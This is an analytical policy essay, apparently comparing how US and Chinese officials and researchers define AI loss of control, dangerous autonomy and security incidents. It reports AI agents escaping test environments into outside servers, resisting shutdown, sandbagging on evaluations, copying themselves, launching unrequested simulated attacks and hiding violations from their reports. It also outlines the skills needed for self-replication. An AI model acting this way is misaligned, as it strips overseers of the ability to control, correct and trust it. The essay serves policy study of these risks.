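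The incident channel could run into the same problem. Suppose an American company's agents escape its control and post thousands of messages supporting independent trade unions on a Chinese social network. This is a serious AI security incident by Chen's list, and Beijing could reasonably use the channel to complain. Washington might accept that the agents should not have escaped, but it would be unlikely to treat the content of the messages as a danger. The two governments could still agree to report the escape if their definition of an incident covered what the agents did without permission and excluded the political effect of what they wrote.

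### Who loses control of what

In English, people lose control of a machine, whereas the subject of the Chinese word shikong is usually the machine, as when a car skids. Tsinghua CISS found no established Chinese definition of shikong for AI and drew on both ideas to write one. Under its definition, an AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene.

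The American experts at Brookings define loss of control more narrowly, as a context in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. They list four possible causes: misalignment (the system's goals differ from what its developers intended), deception, self-improvement and self-replication. An airline chatbot that promises refunds the airline never authorised would meet the first half of the Chinese definition, because it is not doing what its owner intended, but not the American definition, because staff can see what it is doing and switch it off.

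If each government followed its own experts, a promise to report every loss of control would require Beijing to report far more than Washington, and Beijing would not accept that for long. It could adopt the American wording, or both governments could keep the broad definition for research and use a narrower one for the reporting channel.

The Tsinghua paper also applies shikong to knowledge. Using wording from Framework 2.0, it describes a "loss of control" in which terrorists learn from an AI system how to design or make nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. American specialists would normally call this misuse, since the system may be obeying its user, and treat it separately from a model that acts on its own. If a Chinese official proposed talks on shikong and the American interpreter translated it as "loss of control", the official might therefore have terrorists in mind while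 the American delegation thought of an escaped agent.

In the paper, the military law scholar Li Qiang suggests borrowing two legal tests for when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it pays for, trains or equips the group and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered a particular act. In the July break-in, OpenAI arguably had overall control of the agent, which it had built and set to work. It did not have effective control of the break-in, because nobody had ordered it. Officials could therefore both affirm and deny that the agent was "under human control", the phrase the two presidents use most often, and a developer cannot tell from that phrase which test to meet.

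The adjective kekong, "controllable", is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, notes in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's Shanghai speech that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The last meaning is common in the phrase zizhu kekong (自主可控), roughly "independent and controllable". Xi used the phrase in April 2025, when he told the Politburo that China should build its own foundation of AI hardware and software.

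The American glossary distinguishes "controllability", the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output, from "governability", which includes being able to switch off a deployed system that misbehaves. If the two countries jointly promised to keep AI "controllable", an American engineer might take this as a promise of an off switch, while a Chinese procurement official could cite it as a reason to stop buying American chips.

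### How Beijing's wording has changed

Chinese officials have become more willing to talk about shikong since 2024. According to NDTV's *Explained*, the first version of the framework, in September 2024, was also the first to include an explicit scenario. The drafters wrote that they could not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with humans for control. In the second version, a year later, the scenario could begin with a sudden "leap" in intelligence. It also added a principle of preventing loss of control, which an expert commentary on the regulator's website said concerned risks to human survival.

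Xi raised loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but he was speaking about future technologies in general. Arcesati considers his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July his first known mention of the risk specifically for AI. He said AI should always remain under human control and called for attention to neisheng (内生) and yansheng (衍生) risks. NDTV translates these as "intrinsic and derivative" and DigiChina as "inherent and secondary". "Secondary" can suggest that the risks matter less, whereas yansheng only means that they arise from something else.

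Arcesati thinks the reference to inherent risks might show concern about flaws in the models themselves, but she finds it unclear from the speech whether China's leaders worry about misalignment the way international safety researchers do. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a modest but meaningful change, because Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks and Xi gave it a prominent place. She connects this with Chinese models catching up with American ones, but leaves open whether action will follow.

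A day before the speech, the Party's leading theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay that Arcesati reads as pointing towards a wider idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgement and power even when AI is widespread. A company could meet every technical standard for containing its models and still fall short of this idea if its customers relied on the models for all their thinking.

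It is hard to know how much authority the essay carries. *Qiushi* publishes Xi's speeches, which officials have to study, but it also publishes signed articles by officials and scholars, not all of which state settled policy. Arcesati made her reading conditional on taking the essay at face value. An American negotiator would do better to rely on Xi's speech and the framework. The framework's third version, from September 2026, warns that AI has shown a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control, The Korea Times reported.

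### Incidents, lines and explosions

The Chinese version of the nuclear event scale uses shijian for both "event" in the title and "incident" at the lower levels. It uses shigu, "accident", for the upper levels. A Chinese translator could also use shijian for both the White House's "SI incidents" and Bessent's "national security events", though an American lawyer might look for a difference between the two English terms.

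Shigu would be the wrong word for the AI channel because it normally implies that damage has occurred, so it would probably exclude an agent that escaped but caused no damage. Shijian covers near misses, but it is also the word China's Emergency Response Law uses for natural disasters, accidents, disease outbreaks and "social security incidents", a category that includes terrorist attacks and can include riots. An agreement that used shijian without further description would leave room for Chen's political risks to return.

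The Chinese term hongxian literally means "red line", but in Chinese diplomacy it usually marks something China will not negotiate about. When Xi met Biden in Lima in November 2024, he named four red lines that the United States must not challenge, including Taiwan and China's political system. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua researcher, also calls the two presidents' Lima statement on nuclear weapons a "clear red line" in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), published in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. He wants the two countries to look for "mutually acceptable" red lines on AI in nuclear command systems. Unlike Xi's red line on Taiwan, these would work only if the United States accepted them too.

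Dixian, "bottom line", means the least that someone will accept. Xi's "bottom-line thinking", the theme of his January 2019 speech, means preparing for the worst case to prevent it. An American executive might think the same English phrase refers to profits. In Cowhig's translation of Chen's essay, innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". Under this kind of baseline, a developer must keep certain protections while it speeds up, which is compatible with Beijing's rejection of American calls to slow down. Liu's idea of slowing training when risk grows would require more than such a baseline.

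The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965, when he suggested that a machine able to design better machines would set off a rapid chain of improvement. Chinese writers often translate it as zhineng baozha (智能爆炸), where baozha is the word for a bomb going off. Another translation, zhineng baofa (智能爆发), is milder and more ambiguous. Baofa describes the outbreak of a war or an epidemic but also a boom in sales, so a Chinese investor could read a headline about zhineng baofa as good news.

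The two official phrases, "leap" in Framework 2.0 and "self-accelerating trend" in Framework 3.0, also describe different dangers. A leap may come without warning, so the only protection would be to take precautions before training starts. A self-accelerating trend can be measured as it develops, so developers could agree in advance to slow down when the measurements reach a certain point. Liu's graded levels would work much better for a trend than for a leap.

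### "Superintelligence" or "artificial intelligence"?

After the September summit, Trump wrote on social media that Xi "seemed to like" the name "super intelligence", according to Mint. The White House fact sheet described this as an agreement between the two countries. On 26 September a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry replied that China "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". The spokesperson added that all parties could discuss the question and seek consensus as the technology developed. China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account, and its own name for the dialogue still contains "artificial intelligence" (rengong zhineng, 人工智能).

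Respecting a wording means accepting that someone else uses it. The promised channel is still for "SI incidents" in the American text and for AI-related incidents in the Chinese text.

If the Hugging Face break-in were repeated at a Chinese company, whether the channel covered it would depend on what "superintelligence" means. Researchers usually reserve the word for AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was well short of that, so by that definition Washington would have nothing to report. But Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" simply as a new name for AI, and in that sense the channel would cover the break-in. The Chinese name would cover it too, along with a crash caused by a self-driving taxi, which neither government is likely to want on an emergency line.

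The two names do little harm for now, because the administration's usage and the Chinese name refer to roughly the same technology. But a future president may drop Trump's vocabulary, and American lawyers could then argue that the 2026 commitment only ever concerned superintelligence in the researchers' sense. Beijing could make the same argument if one of its own companies had an embarrassing accident. Either government could then justify staying silent without breaking its word.

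The name may also affect what the talks cover. "Superintelligence" directs attention to the most capable future systems and the danger of losing control of them. "Artificial intelligence" leaves room for topics that matter more to Beijing, such as disinformation or other countries' access to the technology. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, argued that defining AI risk has itself become a field of competition. In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it.

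The governments could solve the legal part of the problem without agreeing on a name. An annex could describe the systems it covers, such as general-purpose models that can carry out cyberattacks without step-by-step human direction, and state that the description applies whatever either side calls them. Trump and Beijing could then each keep their preferred words in the title.

### Two glossaries side by side

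Some American and Chinese experts noticed this problem years before the September summit. Since October 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, in which participants do not represent their governments. The participants had met 14 times by June 2026. Brookings (2025) reports that they found early on that they could not understand each other's views precisely without shared definitions.

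The American and Chinese teams each wrote their own definitions, and their institutions published the two unofficial glossaries in parallel. China Daily reported that former Pentagon official Colin Kahl described the result as a "shared glossary", though the teams shared a project rather than a set of definitions. The American team took many of its entries from Defense Department documents, and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) drew heavily on Chinese military dictionaries and national standards.

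The first lists, from August 2024, were mostly about weapons and military command. The teams turned to risk at their twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they proposed 20 risk-related terms, and each team then defined nine of them. The American team's nine include catastrophic risk, controllability, strategic stability and an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". One more term, loss of control, was added in January 2026.

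The Chinese team acknowledged that some terms did not fit. It described "meaningful human control" as an idea from academic papers, not an official military term. It understood the phrase to mean that a human confirms what an autonomous weapon does at critical moments, such as during target verification and just before the strike. The American entry goes further, requiring that operators make informed decisions and know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and that the weapon be properly designed and tested. An officer who approved every target within two seconds might satisfy the Chinese description but would hardly satisfy the American one.

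"Decision point" was another poor match. For the Americans, it is a time and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The closest Chinese idea was the whole process by which a commander receives an order, works out what his superior intends and decides what his troops will do. If a rule required a human at every "decision point", the Americans could apply it to a single moment and the Chinese to that whole process.

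The entries on autonomous weapons differ more seriously. Under the US definition, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention, even when an operator can override it. Tsinghua CISS reports that China wants states to prohibit only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. A weapon counts as unacceptable only if it has at least five features, one of which is that nobody can stop it after activation. A country could therefore support the ban China proposes and still keep any autonomous weapon that a person can stop after activation.

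Liu asks companies to disclose more, but the two glossaries define transparency differently. The American glossary defines it as how much information people can get about an AI system. The Chinese definition also requires that humans be able to understand and trace the system, but it adds that transparency must not harm national interests. The American government keeps secrets for the same reason, but its experts did not write that exception into the definition. A Chinese company that withheld details of an accident to protect national interests could still describe itself as transparent.

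Dong, who took part in the dialogue, told China Daily that the work was partly about "understanding why we define things differently". Dong has also argued that a single framework for AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary. That is probably right for a seminar, where two experts with parallel definitions can ask each other what they mean. But an official on night duty who has to decide whether to call the other capital cannot check definitions with the other side first, and needs one rule that both countries apply.

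The parallel glossaries do not yet provide such a rule. Liu wants the two countries to define dangerous autonomy, security incidents and training pauses. The American glossary partly covers the first with its entries on autonomy and loss of control, but it has no entries for the other two.

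## What makes a model's autonomy dangerous?

People who call an AI system dangerously autonomous may mean that humans have given it too much authority, or that it has done something nobody allowed. If an army lets software select targets, its commanders can reverse that choice by changing their orders. When an AI agent leaves a test environment and enters another company's servers, nobody chose this, and new orders to the staff may not prevent it from happening again. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a roundtable in Athens, treats autonomous weapons and loss of control under separate headings. The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed mostly on autonomous weapons, while Liu Chong's question is mainly about AI agents that escape.

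### Human authority over military AI

The 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them. It allows an AI system to analyse radar data, and even to recommend a launch, as long as a person decides. MIRI, an American group that warns of extinction from AI, paraphrases the commitment more broadly in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), as keeping AI from having control of nuclear weapons. Control of a weapon could include guarding or aiming it.

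Bessent described the November 2026 understanding on military decisions in three ways in one interview. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no major military operation should start without a human.

A rule that humans must take part in any military decision is different from a rule that they must take part only in launching a major operation. Many warships carry guns that, once a sailor has switched them to automatic mode, detect and shoot at incoming missiles within seconds. Such a gun may break the first rule every time it fires, but the second doesn't apply to it. The word "involved" is also ambiguous, because the human involved could be the admiral who ordered the voyage, the sailor who switched on the gun or a sailor who confirms each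 shot.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the two governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Xinhua account cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) does not mention military decisions, so the only source for the details so far is one American official's description.

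A rule of this kind restrains commanders, who could violate it even by using a weapon that obeys every instruction. It would not cover the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July, because that agent had no military authority.

### Five ways to judge unauthorised conduct

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its billing software. The agent comes across an employee's password, uses it to open the salary records, and emails them to the whole department as test data. How dangerous is this agent?

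Capability is what the agent could do if it tried, and it would raise little concern here because opening a file takes no special skill. Propensity is what the agent tends to do when given the chance, which a tester would measure by repeating the task a few hundred times and counting how often the agent opens the file. The company's lawyers would ask about authorisation, or whether anyone entitled to permit the action had done so. An administrator would ask about access, and why the agent could reach the password. Reversibility is whether the staff can stop the agent and undo what it did. They can change the password, but colleagues will still know each other's salaries.

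A definition of dangerous autonomy has to choose among these criteria or combine them. The existing definitions choose differently.

### What the existing definitions count

The computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Yaqin and Stuart Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 to bring Chinese and Western researchers together. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* prohibits any AI system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability. A system that can copy itself unaided crosses the line even if it never does so.

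Under the clause on power, no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". This restricts conduct, so a system capable of such actions can comply by not taking them. But "unduly" is vague. An agent that rents an extra server to finish a job on time has increased its power, and its owner may welcome that.

The remaining clauses cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. The cyberattack clause, quoted by Silicon UK, covers autonomous attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", but the scientists gave no figure for those losses. The deception clause protects the other four limits because, under it, no system should be able to mislead its creators about how likely it is to cross them.

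When IDAIS met again, in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, the participants addressed the mixture of criteria directly. They wanted red lines that concern a system's behaviour, take account of both its capability and its propensity, and allow outsiders to verify compliance. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reported that they also called for research on systems that are safe by design. The Shanghai statement gives better guidance than the Beijing one on how to draw red lines, but less guidance on where to draw them. The fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, returned to possible loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

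American companies define the danger mainly by capability. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. It reaches "Critical" when it can carry out AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI lists self-copying and long-range autonomy separately, as research subjects without the same thresholds. Its description of self-copying covers models that act on instructions as well as those that act on their own initiative.

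Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses critical capability levels, points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protections. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the third version of its policy, and the company added tracked capability levels in April 2026. One critical level concerns a model that understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can no longer rule out that it will undermine human control. Another concerns models that speed up AI research at a destabilising rate. Reaching a critical level triggers a safety case review, in which staff must show in writing how they have reduced the risk, according to AiNews' *DeepMind Expands Frontier Safety Framework with New AI Risk Domains*. The review applies before a public launch and before large-scale use inside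 the company.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, includes among its dangers a model that people rely on heavily, with extensive access to sensitive systems and a moderate capacity to pursue goals and conceal what it is doing. The model does not need a high capacity for either to be dangerous. Under OpenAI's thresholds a model becomes dangerous by becoming more capable, but under Anthropic's description a company could also make an unchanged model dangerous by giving it more access.

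The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a safety group based in Beijing and Singapore, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. They assess a model's capabilities together with the setting in which it works and the source of the threat, which may be a malicious user or the model itself. They then place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can use a green model normally, must strengthen protections for a yellow one, and must suspend development or use of a red one.

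China's official definition puts more emphasis on authorisation. The central clause of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), by the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, covers behaviour that departs from expectations. To complete a task, a model may acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation and get round safeguards. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 released the framework on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the internet regulator (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). Sheehan and Singer had already noted growing concern about loss of control in the previous version in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

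Everything in that clause is something a model does. The drafters also give examples from industry reports, without naming any company. Some models kept working after being ordered to shut down, and others deliberately performed worse when they detected that they were being tested. Models have also broken out of their test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores, which closely matches the July break-in.

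Another clause covers an agent that starts with a legitimate task and then begins a cyberattack nobody ordered. TC260 describes such an agent as forming an intention to attack. Investigators can establish that an attack happened and that nobody permitted it, so a treaty would not need to settle whether software has intentions.

TC260 also lists excessive permissions among the risks of agents, and Chen describes an appendix that would have companies give each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task needs. A human should approve high-risk operations, and companies should withdraw an agent's credentials when they retire it. Chen compares this to managing employees, with hiring, delegation, sign-off and departure.

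An American safety researcher would probably accept much of this. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. But the framework also classifies export controls that cut off chips and software as an inherent AI risk. If American negotiators accepted the whole Chinese list, they would be agreeing that their own chip policy endangers AI safety.

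The framework is also guidance. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that it asks developers to check safety during training but gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to observe it. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said in an interview republished in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators could still use the framework as a yardstick. A policy from May 2026 names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety.

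The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts led by Bengio, puts the most weight on reversibility. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In February 2026, the experts judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause this but were improving in the relevant areas. The billing agent would not meet this definition, because the staff could switch it off.

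| Text | What makes autonomy dangerous | Criteria that decide |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing 2024 | Ability to copy or improve itself unaided; actions that seek undue power | Capability; conduct in the clause on power |
| IDAIS, Shanghai 2025 | Behaviour beyond agreed limits | Capability and propensity |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Ability to automate AI research or major cyberattacks | Capability |
| Flynn and colleagues at Google DeepMind | Ability to evade oversight or greatly speed up AI research | Capability, given the protections in place |
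| Anthropic, 2026 | Heavy reliance on a model that has wide access and some ability to act covertly | Capability and access |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | A dangerous combination of ability, setting and source of threat | Capability, propensity and access |
| TC260, 2026 | Taking permissions or resources without leave; deceiving evaluators; resisting shutdown | Authorisation, propensity and access |
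| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Operation outside anyone's control with no clear way back | Reversibility |

### Has a model already crossed the line on self-copying?

The dispute over self-copying shows how much the choice of criterion matters. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion), had crossed this red line. They gave each model tools to operate a computer that already held its files, and told the model to copy itself. They counted an attempt as successful if a separate, working copy was running.

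BGR reported that Llama copied itself in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine of ten. In one scenario, the model was to copy itself before it could be shut down. In another, each copy was to make another copy, so the chain could continue indefinitely. In a follow-up paper in March 2025, the research team reported that 11 of the 32 systems it tested could copy themselves, including one small enough to run on a personal computer.

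BGR pointed out that the first paper had not been peer reviewed. Ten trials per model is also a small number, though enough to show that copying was possible. A bigger objection is that the researchers had already done the hard parts, so the models did not have to steal their own files, pay for a computer or hide from anyone. Copying files and starting a program is ordinary work for an agent, and a person with the same files could do it in minutes.

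RepliBench, a test suite published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2025, covers the skills a model would need to copy itself: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's parameters, setting up a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. It contains 86 tasks in 20 groups. With ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50% in 15 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent computers but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long. AISI concluded that they posed no credible threat of copying themselves in the real world.

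By December 2025, AISI was reporting success rates of about 60% on its replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023. It still considered success in real conditions unlikely. One reason is that a complete escape needs every step to work. Four independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, would all succeed only about 13% of the time. The real steps are not independent, however, and a model could retry after a failure. Allowing ten attempts may be generous, because on a real network the first failed attempt could alert someone.

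AISI's method of testing the parts separately can miss what happens when a model combines them or has help from a person. Its published results are also older than the agents that left their test environments in the summer of 2026, so they do not establish what the newest models can do.

Fudan and AISI disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Under the Beijing wording, a system should not be able to copy itself without both approval and assistance. A strict reader could say that the Fudan models broke this rule, because they needed no further help after they started. Another reader could reply that the researchers assisted them by providing tools and files. The copying would not break a rule against unauthorised replication, because the researchers had asked for it. The International AI Safety Report would not class the result as loss of control either, because anyone in the laboratory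 could have shut the models down.

If Washington and Beijing had adopted the strict reading in 2024, two models that anyone could already download would have counted as violations. Fudan's result still matters as an early warning because it shows that the last step of an escape is easy, so safety depends on making the earlier steps hard.

### What a model does when given the chance

A model may have a dangerous skill but never use it unless told to. In a simulation reported on 28 September 2026, AISI tested whether models would use such a skill unprompted. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. A supply-chain attack reaches its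 victims through software or a supplier they trust.

The exercise was simulated, so it harmed no real system. Astra also ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are programs that detect and block hacking activity. The 29.2% therefore measures how often this version attacked when it had an opportunity and one of its main protections was off, not how often the released product would attack in ordinary work.

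The comparison between the two models is also hard to interpret because AISI's figures count completed attacks, which require both a willingness to go beyond the assignment and enough skill to succeed. Sol may have shown more restraint than Astra, or it may have tried as often but failed more. Counting attempts and successes separately would help to distinguish these explanations. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a simulation, and TC260 warns that this weakens safety tests.

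Even so, a capability test alone could not have produced this evidence. A company that knows its model can attack still needs to know whether it will do so without being asked. Two equally skilled models fall on the same side of a capability threshold, even if one strays in 29.2% of runs and the other never does.

There is no obvious threshold for propensity. Even at a rate of one in a thousand tasks, an agent that carries out 10,000 tasks a day would exceed its instructions about ten times daily. A company could probably tolerate this if the agent opened the wrong folder each time, but not if it attacked hospitals. A useful definition therefore has to account for what the agent did and what it could access, as well as how often it exceeded its instructions.

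### Red lines or response levels

A fixed red line is appealing because developers find it hard to argue around. A company under commercial pressure can always find reasons to rate a risk at the second-highest level instead of the highest, but it cannot excuse crossing an absolute limit by saying it did so only slightly. Simple limits are also easier for rivals to endorse. After the Beijing meeting, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord spoke of "remarkable agreement" on the limits humanity must never cross, according to Silicon UK. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 urged governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits by the end of 2026.

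That agreement may have been easy partly because the scientists left the hard terms undefined. Both governments could accept a ban on "serious financial losses" and then disagree about whether a loss of ten million dollars was serious. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, researchers in Beijing, propose red lines for the people behind AI as well as for the systems. This could make the lines easier to enforce, since a court can establish whether a company connected a model to the internet after it failed a test much more easily than it can establish what the model is able to do.

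Red lines based on capability also become outdated quickly. Self-copying was a plausible sign of danger in March 2024, but nine months later researchers at Fudan University had achieved a version of it with free software. Governments that had adopted this red line would have had to ban ordinary models or quietly stop enforcing it, and either choice would have made the next red line less credible.

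China has moved towards grading AI risk. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, notes that the 2025 framework introduced principles for doing so. The 2026 version puts more weight on those principles and on matching protections to the level of risk, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published by 央广网, the website of China's national radio. Wen, the law professor, would rather raise safety requirements when a new system turns out to be riskier, and lower them when it does not, than look for one permanent balance between safety and innovation. Li Yangchun, a researcher at one of the institutes that helped draft the framework, also wants the tests to change as the technology does.

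Chen reports that the new framework has five levels of risk. TC260 says it grades risk by the setting in which an AI system works, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. These criteria suit a medical chatbot with millions of users, but they may suit an unreleased laboratory model less well, because it has no customers and its official setting is a closed test. OpenAI's agent had no customers and no official use outside its evaluation when it reached Hugging Face. For the incidents that most concern the two governments, access and propensity would probably be better guides than the number of users.

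Chinese officials have published three versions of the framework in three years, and American companies revise their policies about as often. Revisions keep response levels useful, but they are also another weakness, because a rival may suspect that a country moved a threshold just before one of its own models would have crossed it. The two countries would therefore need a schedule for revising a shared scale together. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that better verification will not remove politics from deciding where to place red lines or what to restrain. Politics will also affect where each level of a graded scale is set.

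A testing error of a few points can put a model on the wrong side of any threshold. METR, an American research group that tests AI models, drafted a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), in which a developer compares test results with risk tiers and leaves a safety margin. If dangerous results start at 20%, for instance, the developer might respond at 10%. The margin matters more when the next level is hard to reverse.

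The two governments could combine the approaches, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI did. In their first round of tests, in July 2025, no model reached the red zone. Most stayed in the green zone for self-copying and deception, but some models that reason at length before they answer reached yellow. Developers could see from the yellow results which models to watch, which they could not have done with a red line alone.

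### A sample scale applied to one agent

The following scale is an illustration that no government or company has adopted. It starts with whether an action was authorised, because experts in both countries can recognise an action that nobody permitted, and then adds the other criteria.

| Level | What tests or records show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent stays within its permissions, and staff can stop it at once | Routine testing and records |
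| 1 | It exceeds its permissions inside a sandbox, openly and with effects that staff can undo | More tests; removal of access it does not need |
| 2 | It does so repeatedly, conceals it, or has the skills to get out | Tighter isolation; human approval of risky actions; outside review |
| 3 | It enters an outside system without permission or resists an order to stop, but staff regain control | Immediate suspension of the agent; full investigation |
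| 4 | Staff cannot stop it, or it causes serious harm that nobody can undo | Emergency action to contain it |

Suppose a company is developing an agent to repair faults in other companies' software. In January, the agent completes 200 test runs without exceeding its permissions, which puts it at level 0. But an agent that exceeds its permissions in 1.5% of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of achieving the same result. A careful company would therefore run more tests before connecting the agent to anything important.

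In March, the company replaces the underlying model with a more capable one. The new agent opens a forbidden file in three of 200 runs and says so in its report each time. This puts it at level 1. The engineers remove its access to the file and find no violations in the next 200 runs.

Before moving the agent back to level 0, the engineers should put a different forbidden file within its reach and see whether it leaves that file alone. They have changed what the agent can reach, but they may not have changed what it tends to do.

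In May, the agent opens the new file in 12 runs and leaves this out of its report in four of them. Nothing has left the sandbox and no customer has lost anything, but concealment puts the agent at level 2. The company tightens the isolation, requires a human to approve risky actions and calls in outside reviewers. In June, before the reviewers have finished, the agent gets into a customer's server during a test. Engineers stop it after ten minutes and find no damage, but this still counts as level 3.

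A red line against entering outside systems without permission would have prompted no response until June, whereas one against being able to enter them might have stopped the project in March, when the more capable model arrived and before the agent had broken any rule. A scale based on the number of users could have left the agent near the bottom throughout, because it had no users.

American and Chinese testers could still disagree about the May result. An American institute might treat the omissions as careless reporting while a Chinese one considers them deception, or the other way round. They could avoid arguing about the agent's motives by agreeing in advance that any unreported violation counts as concealment. If they still disagreed, the company could apply the higher level until the institutes had repeated the test together. This would mean a few weeks of extra caution, but Japan's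 month of uncertainty over the Fukushima rating suggests that waiting for agreement could take just as long.

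## When does a model's behaviour count as a security incident?

The repair agent in the sample scale spent ten minutes in a customer's server during a test and did no damage. Its developer probably wouldn't have to tell anyone under California's AI law or China's rules on cybersecurity incidents. Three US agencies published guidance in October 2026 that classifies the event as a "control incident", but reporting it is voluntary.

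Most existing rules start with the harm an event caused, while the October guidance starts with whether the agent broke the limits its operator had set.

### Definitions that start with harm

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records, and has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the text reproduced by AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of four events:

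- someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The event must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

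Only SB 53's deception clause applies when no harm has occurred. If someone stole a frontier model's parameters, the law would not require a report until somebody got hurt. Legislators chose this result. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, changes to the bill narrowed some categories to events that cause harm.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 used the term "safety incident", which could include a model acting without any user's request if this showed a higher risk of critical harm. A 2026 amendment replaced the term with California's "critical safety incident". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amended law as much closer to California's SB 53. The amended text, as reproduced by IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, requires a report to include the same four facts as in California. The law takes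 effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the EU's fundamental-rights rules, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report such incidents since August 2025. A separate reporting duty applies to high-risk systems, such as those that run infrastructure. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so this duty will probably have little effect before then.

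The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. One of its examples is a model that copies its own parameters to an outside system.

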